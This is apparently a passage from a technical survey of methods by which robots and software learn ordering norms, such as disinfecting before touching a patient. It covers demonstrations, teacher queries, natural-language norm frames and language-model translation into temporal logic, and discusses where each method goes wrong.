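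Scheutz and Little (2025), in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, infer norms from demonstrators who they assume follow them. Their first algorithm works state by state:

- The first action observed in a state becomes obligatory there.
- If a demonstrator later does something else in the same state, all the actions observed there become permitted.
- Actions never observed in a state count as forbidden, unless the robot has other evidence.

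The robot then learns its task by trial and error, choosing only among obligatory and permitted actions. In a simulated supermarket, it had to find its way to the shopping baskets. Its state was its position on one of 437 squares, 88 of which were inaccessible or already at the goal. From 1,000 demonstrations, the algorithm assigned an obligatory action to 278 of the other 349 squares. The robot completed the task nearly every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

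The algorithm learns quickly and cautiously, but most of the 278 obligations it recorded are probably not norms. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to reach the baskets in few steps without violations. If the demonstrator always went north from some square, the algorithm recorded a duty to go north, even if going west would have broken no rule. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may simply be the best one. More demonstrations from the same program wouldn't help much, because it would mostly repeat its choices.

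The algorithm can also miss a required order. If the dispenser hangs next to the bed and the state records only the nurse's position, she disinfects her hands and touches the patient in the same state. The algorithm then permits both actions in that state, so the robot may touch the patient before disinfecting. As with rewards, the designer must first add to the state whether the nurse's hands are clean.

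### Higher-level duties without an order

The second algorithm looks for norms that don't depend on a particular state. It finds the states that all demonstrations pass through, compares each with the next, and turns every change into a duty. Scheutz and Little applied it to two trajectories of the full shopping task, with different shopping lists, and treated states as shared if the shopper was in the same place. At one shared location neither shopper had a basket, and by the next both did, so the algorithm inferred a duty to have a basket eventually. It inferred duties to put something in the basket, to pay and to be at the exit in the same way.

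The paper says that the learner can keep the order of such duties, and gives this formula, in which **O** means "it is obligatory that" (not "once", as earlier):

$$\mathbf{F}\big(\mathbf{O}\,\mathit{has}(\mathit{agent},\mathit{basket}) \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{O}\,\mathit{paid}(\mathit{agent},\mathit{items})\big)$$

The formula requires that the shopper eventually have a basket and, at that point or later, have paid. Like $\mathbf{F}(d \wedge \mathbf{F}t)$, it is too weak, because it allows paying before fetching the basket. The published algorithm instead outputs a separate $\mathbf{F}\mathbf{O}(p)$ for each change *p*, with no order between them.

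The simulator contains a real ordering norm for comparison. Its shoplifting monitor reports a violation whenever a shopper leaves with food they haven't paid for. The table compares this norm with duties to pay and to leave, first separately and then nested as in the formula above. Each duty counts as satisfied if its event happens.

| Run | No shoplifting | $\mathbf{F}\mathit{pay} \wedge \mathbf{F}\mathit{leave}$ | $\mathbf{F}(\mathit{pay} \wedge \mathbf{F}\mathit{leave})$ |
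|---|---|---|---|
| take food, pay, leave | yes | yes | yes |
| take food, leave, pay | no | **yes** | no |
| take food, leave, pay, leave | no | **yes** | **yes** |
| leave without taking anything | yes | **no** | **no** |

The bold entries are wrong. The algorithm already goes through the shared states in order, so it could output a precedence formula for each pair of events instead. For paying and leaving, this would be $\mathit{pay}\,\mathbf{R}\,\neg\mathit{leave}$, which correctly rejects the second and third runs. It still wrongly rejects the last run, because the norm applies only to shoppers who have unpaid food. The right formula is $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{leave} \rightarrow \neg\mathit{unpaid})$. To learn it, the robot needs an atom for unpaid food and a demonstration in which somebody leaves with nothing.

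This repair would also pick up accidental orders. The four duties form six pairs, and each pair would get an order. More trajectories wouldn't remove any of these orders, because the demonstrator's plan always went from basket to food to checkout to exit. "Basket before food" would therefore look as well supported as "pay before leaving", although none of the simulator's norm monitors requires a basket.

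### Two earlier methods from the same laboratory

The group had previously split the problem into learning the formulas and learning their weights. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) searched for the formula itself, looking for a short one that the demonstrated behaviour violated much less than random behaviour would. They used genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate formulas and keeps the best.

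In one test, a vacuum-cleaning robot followed the rule $\mathbf{G}((\bigcirc\mathit{vacuum})\,\mathbf{U}\,\mathit{roomClean})$, roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The results of all 20 search runs included "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", but none included the original rule. The second formula is shorter than the original and fits the demonstrations slightly better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they lead to the same trajectories. But they drop the "until", so the search still failed to recover the ordering norm. The three demonstrations were identical, so they couldn't show what the robot would have done in other circumstances. The world had only 77 states, but the version of the method that accounts for actions took about nine hours per run.

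Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, took the formulas as given and learned their weights. The method compares the demonstrator's observed policy $\pi_o$ with the policy $\pi_w$ predicted by a set of weights *w*, in which actions with a lower violation cost are more likely. It measures the difference in each state by relative entropy:

$$D(\pi_o \,\|\, \pi_w) = \sum_a \pi_o(a)\,\log\frac{\pi_o(a)}{\pi_w(a)}$$

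This is zero if the policies are the same. The method then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total over the run.

The test used a 3 × 3 grid in which the agent should stay in a good cell and avoid a bad one on the direct route to it. For each of four sets of weights, the method received ten episodes of ten steps. For three of the four sets, the learned weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learned weights were less accurate than the policies, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. For example, the agent takes the same route whether avoiding the bad cell matters twice or nine times as much as reaching the good one. As with planning, running time grows exponentially with the number of norms.

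If a designer gives this method both "disinfect before touching" and "look at the clock before disinfecting", the second will probably get a positive weight even if it is only a habit. If looking at the clock before or after disinfecting is otherwise equally good, a weight of zero predicts that the nurse looks first half the time. If she always looks first, the relative entropy in that state is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and a positive weight reduces it. Conflicts are more informative. For example, if the nurse skips the clock on busy days but still disinfects, the habit must have a low weight.

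Kasenberg planned to combine the two methods so that an agent could learn a set of norms and their weights together.

### Assigning probabilities to ordering constraints

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, restrict the search to formulas with three kinds of parts: conditions that must always be true, subtasks that the agent must complete, and orders between subtasks. The ordering constraints have the form

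$$\pi_1 \rightarrow (\neg\omega_2\,\mathbf{U}\,\omega_1)$$

Here $\pi_1$ means that subtask 1 is required, and $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ mean that subtasks 1 and 2 are complete. The designer supplies the atoms, and the program estimates the probability of each combination of constraints. On the ward, this form can express $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$, but not a requirement to disinfect again for each touch.

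When two formulas both fit a demonstration, the method favours the stricter one. Each additional constraint doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, so across ten such demonstrations it raises their combined likelihood by a factor of 1,024. The idea is that if the constraint weren't real, it would be a coincidence that every demonstration satisfied it. Shah and colleagues tried a version without this preference, and it favoured simple formulas that ruled out very little. The preference therefore lets the method learn orders from good examples alone, but it also causes the method to treat the demonstrators' habits as rules.

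In a simulation, an agent had to visit five places, three of them in a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) added a case with five places and no required order, and with ten or more demonstrations the true formula was the most probable. The coin-flip arithmetic predicts this result if the simulated agents vary the order freely, since five places form ten pairs and ten demonstrations leave only 0.02 accidental orders on average.

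The researchers also recorded people setting a dinner table 71 times. The large plate had to come before the small plate, and the small plate before the bowl. The results depended on which patterns of order the program treated as likely in advance. When it favored separate chains of subtasks, the true formula was always among its top five candidates. (The 2018 paper says only that the method identified the formula.) When it favored branching orders, it learned an extra rule that the fork must come before the spoon, even with all 71 demonstrations.

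Four demonstrations broke this extra constraint, and the other 67 satisfied it. The researchers had set the penalty so that one violation cancels four conforming demonstrations, so the four violations cancel only 16 of the 67. As a rough guide, a habit that people follow more than 80% of the time can be learned as a constraint at this penalty. Some of the 67 may not be evidence about order, because a table setting that needs no fork satisfies the constraint automatically.

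Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the learned and true formulas, measured by the share of parts they have in common. This measure counts a missing "disinfect before touching" the same as an extra "fork before spoon". Their claim that extra ordering constraints don't cause incorrect behaviour is true of setting a dinner table, but on a hospital ward an extra constraint can delay the robot in an emergency or make it impossible to find a plan.

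### How hard the search is

In the general problem, a program is given good and bad traces and must find a formula, within a given size, that all the good traces satisfy and all the bad ones violate. *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples* (2021) proves that this is NP-complete for three restricted versions of LTL, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) extends the hardness result to full LTL. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (2024) shows that the problem is NP-hard even when "or" is the only operator, as long as the number of atoms can grow. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) covers LTL without "until" and cites a 2025 study by Bordais, Neider and Roy that includes "until".

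These results are less of an obstacle for ordering norms, because ten actions allow only 90 constraints of the form "X before Y", and a program can quickly check each one against every trace. The difficulty is deciding which of the remaining constraints are norms, and faster computation doesn't help with that.

### Negative examples

Adding bad runs to the demonstrations isn't enough to remove an accidental order. Suppose the true norm is "disinfect before touching" and the robot has learned "look at the clock, then disinfect, then touch". Any run that breaks the true norm also breaks the stricter learned one, so the robot already classifies every bad run correctly. Only a good run in which the nurse disinfects before looking at the clock can show that the clock doesn't matter.

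Bad runs help indirectly, because they let the program look for the simplest formula instead of the strictest. But the simplest formula can also be wrong. If the hospital accepts "clock, disinfect, touch" and rejects "clock, touch, disinfect", the formula $\bigcirc d$ separates them and is shorter than $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$, but it only requires the nurse to disinfect at the second step. An accepted run with an idle step at the start would rule it out. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022) addresses the case where no bad runs are available.

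### Questions to the teacher

When a robot is unsure whether a run is acceptable, it can learn from the teacher's judgment whether the answer is yes or no. In *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020) had the robot perform the run whose estimated chance of being acceptable was closest to 50% and ask the teacher to judge it. In simulations, this led to more accurate formulas than using the same number of runs with only demonstrations. A robot that learned from demonstrations alone often became highly confident in a wrong formula, possibly because repeated identical demonstrations increased its confidence in an overly strict one.

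They then asked 27 people to teach a robot to set a table by giving two demonstrations and answering three questions from the robot. The true formula was the most probable one for 14 of 21 people on one task and for 2 of 6 on a harder task with optional and forbidden items. Yet all 27 robots set the table correctly in every test, so correct behaviour in a few tests is weak evidence that a robot has learned the right norm.

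A ward robot can't ask questions this way, because the most informative run may be one where it touches a patient with a dirty gripper. It has to describe the run or show it in a simulator instead.

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) ask a teacher only whether traces are acceptable. Their program keeps all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far, picks two of them, and finds a trace that satisfies only one. The teacher's answer eliminates at least one formula. The program identified all 36 target formulas, including $\neg o\,\mathbf{U}\,k$, "don't open the door until you have the key". On average, it needed about 16 labelled traces when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments. Both averages include the ten traces it started with.

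These numbers come with several conditions:

- **The teacher was a program that never made mistakes.** One wrong answer would eliminate the true formula for good. On a real ward this could easily happen, since nurses and physicians disagreed about what counts as the patient zone.
- **The program knew the size of the target to within one symbol.** By their count, $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$ has three symbols, but the weak version, $(\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d) \vee \mathbf{G}\neg t$, has six. If the designer expects the strong version and stops the search at four, the program can't find the weak one.
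- **The program compared all the remaining formulas.** When it compared only the three most promising alternatives each time, it often stopped early with a wrong formula. In the environments, 60 random test runs exposed only 3 of 135 such errors, because ordinary runs rarely reached the cases that mattered.

If the hospital is interested only in orders between pairs of actions, the designer can choose the questions by hand. Suppose the nurse always greets the patient, looks at the clock, disinfects and touches, in that order. This gives six pairs. Four questions can be enough:

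| Run shown to the staff | Verdict | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| disinfect, clock, greet, touch | accept | The order of greeting, clock and disinfecting is free |
| greet, disinfect, touch, clock | accept | The clock needn't come before touching |
| greet, clock, touch, disinfect | reject | Disinfecting must come before touching |
| clock, disinfect, touch, greet | reject | Greeting must come before touching |

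The last run also changes the order of greeting, clock and disinfecting, but the first answer showed that this is acceptable. If the norms concern only pairs of actions, the rejection must be about the order of greeting and touching. Different answers could require more questions.

### Reasons for the order

People seldom need fifty demonstrations to see that the clock is irrelevant, because they know why nurses disinfect. A program can represent such knowledge as prior odds. Suppose that, before seeing any demonstrations, the designer sets the odds that "disinfect before touching" is a rule at 20 to 1, because contact spreads germs, and the odds that "clock before disinfecting" is a rule at 1 to 100. If nurses would keep either order 95% of the time without a rule, ten visits in which they keep both orders multiply both odds by 1.7, to about 33 to 1 and 1 to 60. Nearly all of the difference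 between these odds comes from the designer's prior knowledge.

The hints that Roy and Huang tested are a step in this direction, although they describe a requirement without explaining it. They are answers to questions such as "Do any events happen in the wrong order?", followed by which events and in what order. Correct hints reduced the number of labelled traces by up to 16%. With incorrect hints, the program found the right formula in only 54% to 74% of runs when it used the hints to exclude formulas, but in every run when it used them only to decide which formulas to compare first. A designer who believes that an order has a reason should therefore use that belief to choose which runs to show the staff first, and still ask about the others.

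## Learning the order from what people say

A recording of a nurse who looks at the clock and then disinfects her hands doesn't show which action is required, but she can say which. "You must disinfect" states a norm, while "people often look at the clock" reports a habit. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that learns both kinds of statement and distinguishes between them. It stores them as norm frames, records with a slot for each part of a norm.

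### Norm frames

| Slot | What it holds | "You should not eat in the library" |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What must be true for the norm to apply | the agent is in a library |
| Behaviour | The action the norm is about | the agent eats |
| Evaluation | Obligatory, optional or impermissible | impermissible |
| Prevalence | How often people do it | empty |

A parser turns the sentence into logical statements, and a set of rules then searches these for the contents of each slot. "Must", "should" and plain commands give "obligatory", "may" and "can" give "optional", and "must not" and "do not" give "impermissible". The rules also help choose between the meanings of a word. In "you can run in the park", they require a human action, which excludes "run" as in running water.

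People seldom state a norm all at once. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives the example of a speaker who mentions that Mary was wearing shoes, later that she was in a home in Korea, and later still that she shouldn't have done it. A frame can start with empty slots that are filled as the conversation goes on, whereas $\neg t\,\mathbf{W}\,d$ has no meaning until both atoms are in place. The program doesn't use this advantage yet, because it looks for all the parts of a norm in a single sentence.

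Filling a slot later can also go wrong. In another of Olson's examples, Karli forbids cooking peppers with a plastic spatula and later adds that it's fine while her son is asleep. Olson puts "her son is asleep" in the empty context slot and leaves the evaluation at "impermissible". As written, the frame now forbids the cooking only while her son is asleep, which is when Karli allows it. Her second remark needs its own frame, with the evaluation "optional".

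Olson tested the program on 105 sentences. Fifty of them stated norms and were taken from sources such as etiquette books and websites. The other 55 were similar sentences without a norm, such as "Karli yelled in the library". The program found 48 of the 50 norms and ignored 53 of the 55 other sentences. All 48 frames had the right contents. For example, it missed the norm "You can play songs at concerts" and wrongly took "Jack was reading on the airplane" for a norm. Olson calls the 105 sentences a training dataset, so the program would probably do worse on sentences from a real ward.

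The 2021 program can also combine statements from several people. Each statement puts a weight of 0.9 on its own evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Suppose two nurses say that the robot must disinfect and a third says that it's optional. The program multiplies the weights, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest:

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1}{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.001} \approx 0.91$$

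This passes the program's threshold of 0.9, so the program classifies disinfecting as obligatory. With 21 nurses against 20, the result is still about 0.91. A majority of one is therefore always enough, and a visitor's opinion counts as much as an infection-control nurse's.

### Entering the ward rule

Suppose a nurse says, "Disinfect your gripper before touching a patient." This is a command, so the evaluation is "obligatory" and the behaviour is disinfecting. Olson's rules for the context slot find only places and times, so they would probably drop "before touching a patient". The frame would then make disinfecting obligatory without linking it to touching, and a robot that disinfects only after touching the patient would comply.

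None of the frame's slots relates two actions in time. Putting "touching a patient" in the context slot gives the wrong order, because Olson requires that the context can be true before the behaviour. The frame would then mean "once you are touching a patient, disinfect".

The designer can instead forbid touching while the gripper is unclean:

- **Context:** gripper *g* is unclean for patient *p*
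- **Behaviour:** the robot touches *p* with *g*
- **Evaluation:** impermissible

This has the same effect as $\mathbf{G}(t \rightarrow \mathit{clean})$, and the variables apply it separately to each gripper and patient.

But the frame no longer mentions disinfecting. Other software has to record that disinfecting makes a gripper clean, and if a nurse asks what the robot must do before touching a patient, the frame doesn't contain the answer. The learner would also need a new condition for each "before" norm it learns. For example, "Check for allergies before giving a drug" needs the condition "allergies not checked", which none of Olson's rules creates.

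An extra slot for a temporal formula would preserve the order, but it would not fit the rest of the system. To find conflicts between norms, the software checks whether one behaviour is a special case of another, as lifting a patient is a special case of touching one. With formulas, it would have to compare sets of runs instead. The software also has to decide whether a single action is permissible now, and to do that with a formula about a whole run, it would need a record of what has already happened.

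A better design might keep the formula outside the frame and use the state of the formula's automaton as the context. The frame would then forbid touching while the automaton for the ward rule is in *waiting*. Both actions and their order would stay in the formula, and the frame would still contain an ordinary behaviour that the software can compare with others.

### When a later statement changes an earlier one

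People add exceptions and change their minds. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, give rules for working out what a person currently allows from everything they have said. The rules treat both "obligatory" and "optional" as permissions. For sensitive actions, anything the person hasn't permitted is forbidden. A permission applies unless a prohibition defeats it, which can happen in two ways:

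- The person later states a prohibition whose behaviour is at least as broad as the permission's.
- The person states, earlier or later, a prohibition that covers the action in question but not everything the permission covers.

For example, suppose Karli permits the software to share her medical records but forbids it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The prohibition is narrower, so it is an exception to the permission, whichever she says first. If she instead forbids sharing any records and later permits sharing prescriptions with her husband, the permission is the exception.

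These rules compare how broad the behaviours are, but not the contexts. On the ward, the result can therefore depend on whether the designer puts "unclean" in the context slot or describes the behaviour as "touching with an unclean gripper". The table applies the rules to a touch with an unclean gripper:

| Statements, in order | "Unclean" in the context | "Unclean" in the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
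| "You may touch patients", then the ward rule | forbidden | forbidden |
| The ward rule, then "You may touch patients" | **allowed** | forbidden |
| The ward rule, then "In an emergency, you may touch patients" | allowed in an emergency | **forbidden** |
| The ward rule, then "In an emergency, you may touch patients with an unclean gripper" | allowed in an emergency | allowed in an emergency |
| The same emergency exception, then the ward rule | **forbidden** | **forbidden** |

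The bold entries are probably not what the speaker meant. In the second row, a casual "you may touch patients" cancels the ward rule if "unclean" is in the context, because the two behaviours are then equally broad and the later statement overrides the earlier one. Putting "unclean" in the behaviour slot is safer, but staff then have to mention the unclean gripper when they state an exception. In the last row, a nurse who repeats the ward rule at the next morning's briefing deletes the emergency exception under either version, so the software should tell her beforehand which exceptions she would remove.

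### Norms as preconditions on plans

In the 2026 system, a plan is a list of actions with preconditions, one of which is that the person concerned permits the action. The test program, SocialBot, is a chatbot on Microsoft Teams. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up Karli's preferences and checks whether her statements permit telling Jan. If they don't, it replies, "Sorry I can't say."

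The software checks a plan's precondition when the plan starts, which causes a problem for ordering norms. Suppose the ward robot has a single plan, "disinfect, then touch", with the precondition that touching is permissible. The gripper is still unclean at the check, so the software rejects a good plan. If the plan is instead "lower the neighbour's bed rail, then touch", a clean gripper passes the check but is contaminated before it reaches the patient. The designer has to give touching its own plan, so that the check happens immediately before contact.

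Olson and colleagues tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, and it answered correctly in all of them. In each dialogue, one user states two preferences and two norms, and another user then asks about the preferences. In one case, Plato likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits sharing his preferences about juice. Neither norm is broader than the other, so the prohibition takes precedence where they overlap, and SocialBot tells Socrates neither preference.

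The dialogues cover every combination of conflict type and statement order that the researchers considered, so they are good evidence that the software applies the rules correctly. They are much weaker evidence about how it would handle ordinary speech or other kinds of norm. The only action in them is sharing a preference, and the software uses one person's norms at a time, so it can't weigh a nurse's instructions against a patient's wishes.

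The most serious limit for the ward is that obligations never prompt action. "You must disinfect" only makes disinfecting permissible, so the robot can get stuck at the bedside, as it can with a guard that only blocks actions.

### Talking about temporal-logic norms

In the dialogue system of Kasenberg and colleagues, the planner works directly with temporal-logic norms, so an obligation does lead to action. If the robot is told to leave a shop with everything the user wants, it tries to do so within its other norms. The language is narrower, though, because the part of the system that handles English can't produce "until".

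The user adds a norm by saying "you must" or "you must not" and removes one by saying "you don't have to" or "you may". The user can also ask which rules the robot follows, which it broke and why. The word "suppose" introduces a hypothetical change. For instance, the user can say, "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything", ask what the robot would have done, and then say "make it so" to adopt the change.

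This is a useful check for an ordering norm because a nurse can hear, before the norm takes effect, what the robot would do. If it would disinfect after touching the patient, she knows the software has interpreted her instruction incorrectly.

"You may" works differently in the two systems. In SocialBot, it adds a permission that can coexist with a broader prohibition. In Kasenberg and colleagues' system, it removes a norm, and the user has to state that norm exactly. To add an emergency exception in their system, a nurse therefore has to remove the ward rule and add a new version that includes the exception. She can't add it by saying "in an emergency, you may touch patients with an unclean gripper".

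The newest norm also outranks all the others. If a nurse says "you must not leave the corridor" to keep the robot out of the way during cleaning, that norm outranks the norm against letting patients fall. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could show what it would do with the new norm at different ranks and ask which the user prefers, and that it could accept some changes only from trusted users.

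### Language models as translators

A language model can translate a much wider range of sentences than either system. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, compared translators on three sets of English instructions. A translation counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula:

| Translator | 678 instructions for a mobile robot | 1,992 sentences with nested formulas | 599 commands for a mine rover |
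|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Small classifier | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Small language model (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

The last two were trained for the task and can run on the robot itself. For simple instructions, the classifier classifies the sentence on a fixed set of questions, such as whether it mentions a place to avoid, and a program builds the formula from the results. This takes about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, so it would suit a hospital that doesn't want to send instructions to an outside server.

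These scores measure agreement with the reference formulas, which follow conventions that don't suit norms. Schön and colleagues translate "visit street 5, then house 4" as $\mathbf{F}(\mathit{street5} \wedge \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{house4})$. This is reasonable for an errand, but the same convention turns "disinfect, then touch the patient" into $\mathbf{F}(d \wedge \mathbf{F}t)$, which wrongly accepts the sequence $t, d, t$, where the robot first touches the patient before disinfecting.

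Their formula for avoiding one place until reaching another uses strong until, although the corresponding published pattern uses weak until. "Don't touch the patient until you have disinfected" would therefore become $\neg t\,\mathbf{U}\,d$, and a translator would score lower for choosing the weak version.

Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 formulas at random, expressed each in four English versions, and found that models translated the English into LTL less accurately as the formulas and their automata grew. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model they tested, got 69% right when the prompt included examples. It got 48% when they turned the sentences into instructions for a robot moving between coloured regions. The ward rule is much simpler than most of these formulas, so a model should do better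 on it.

One example in their prompt leaves out the "always" that would make the rule apply at every step, as people often do. It translates "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" as $p_1 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}p_2$, which requires prop_2 only if prop_1 holds at the first step. A model that follows this example may translate "if you touch a patient, your gripper must be clean" as a rule about only the first step of the shift.

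The connecting word also matters, but the scores above aren't broken down by word, so they don't show the error rate for "before". *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that models generally did better on requirements with a clear "until" or "if … then" structure. In an aerospace example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), the older model GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple negation and left out the "until" operator. A similar mistake with "don't touch the patient unless you have disinfected" could give $\mathbf{G}(\neg d \rightarrow \neg t)$. Since *d* is true only at the step when disinfection ends, this formula forbids the good run "*d*, then *t*".

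The translator can also use the wrong atoms. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o prompted without examples produced an equivalent formula for only 8.3% of requirements, mainly because its atoms didn't match the supplied ones. Giving the translator a fixed list of atoms and rejecting any other name catches invented atoms, but not a listed atom used in place of the right one, such as *d* instead of *clean*.

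### Checking the translation with the speaker

In Bayat and colleagues' system, a program translates the formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it before the system controls anything. This catches a wrong atom or a missing condition. But the program translates $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$ as "$\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ holds", so a nurse who meant the weak "until" would see the word she used and approve the strong one.

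Having a language model rephrase the sentence more naturally adds another source of error. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, and their rewrites changed 29.3% of all paraphrases. This raised the average scores by about ten percentage points.

Sample traces avoid the problem because the nurse judges what the robot does instead of how a sentence describes it. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) includes example traces with its test sentences and notes that existing translators don't take traces as input. A designer can still use traces after translation, as with a handwritten formula.

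Some recent work also keeps several readings of an ambiguous sentence. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) returns a set of candidate formulas. The dataset in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) includes ambiguous sentences whose correct translation must include both readings. A robot can act on only one reading, so it has to ask which one the speaker meant.

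Take the sentence "Disinfect your gripper before touching patients." One disinfection might be enough for the whole shift, for one patient or for one touch. The robot might also have to disinfect even if it touches nobody. That makes six readings, and three short runs can separate them:

| Run shown to the nurse | One per shift | One per patient | One per touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfect, touch Mr Adams, touch Ms Brown | accept | reject | reject |
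| Disinfect, touch Mr Adams, touch Mr Adams again | accept | accept | reject |
| Touch nobody and don't disinfect | accept, unless disinfection is always required | accept, unless disinfection is always required | accept, unless disinfection is always required |

If the nurse rejects the first run and accepts the other two, she wants a new disinfection for each patient and none on a shift without touching. If she accepts the first run, the second is no longer needed to choose a reading, but it's worth showing anyway, because rejecting it would fit none of the six readings. In that case, either she misunderstood a run or she has a rule in mind that her sentence didn't mention.

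The learner should show these runs even when a language model gives the same formula every time. Repeated agreement may only mean that the model always follows the same convention for "until" or "then".
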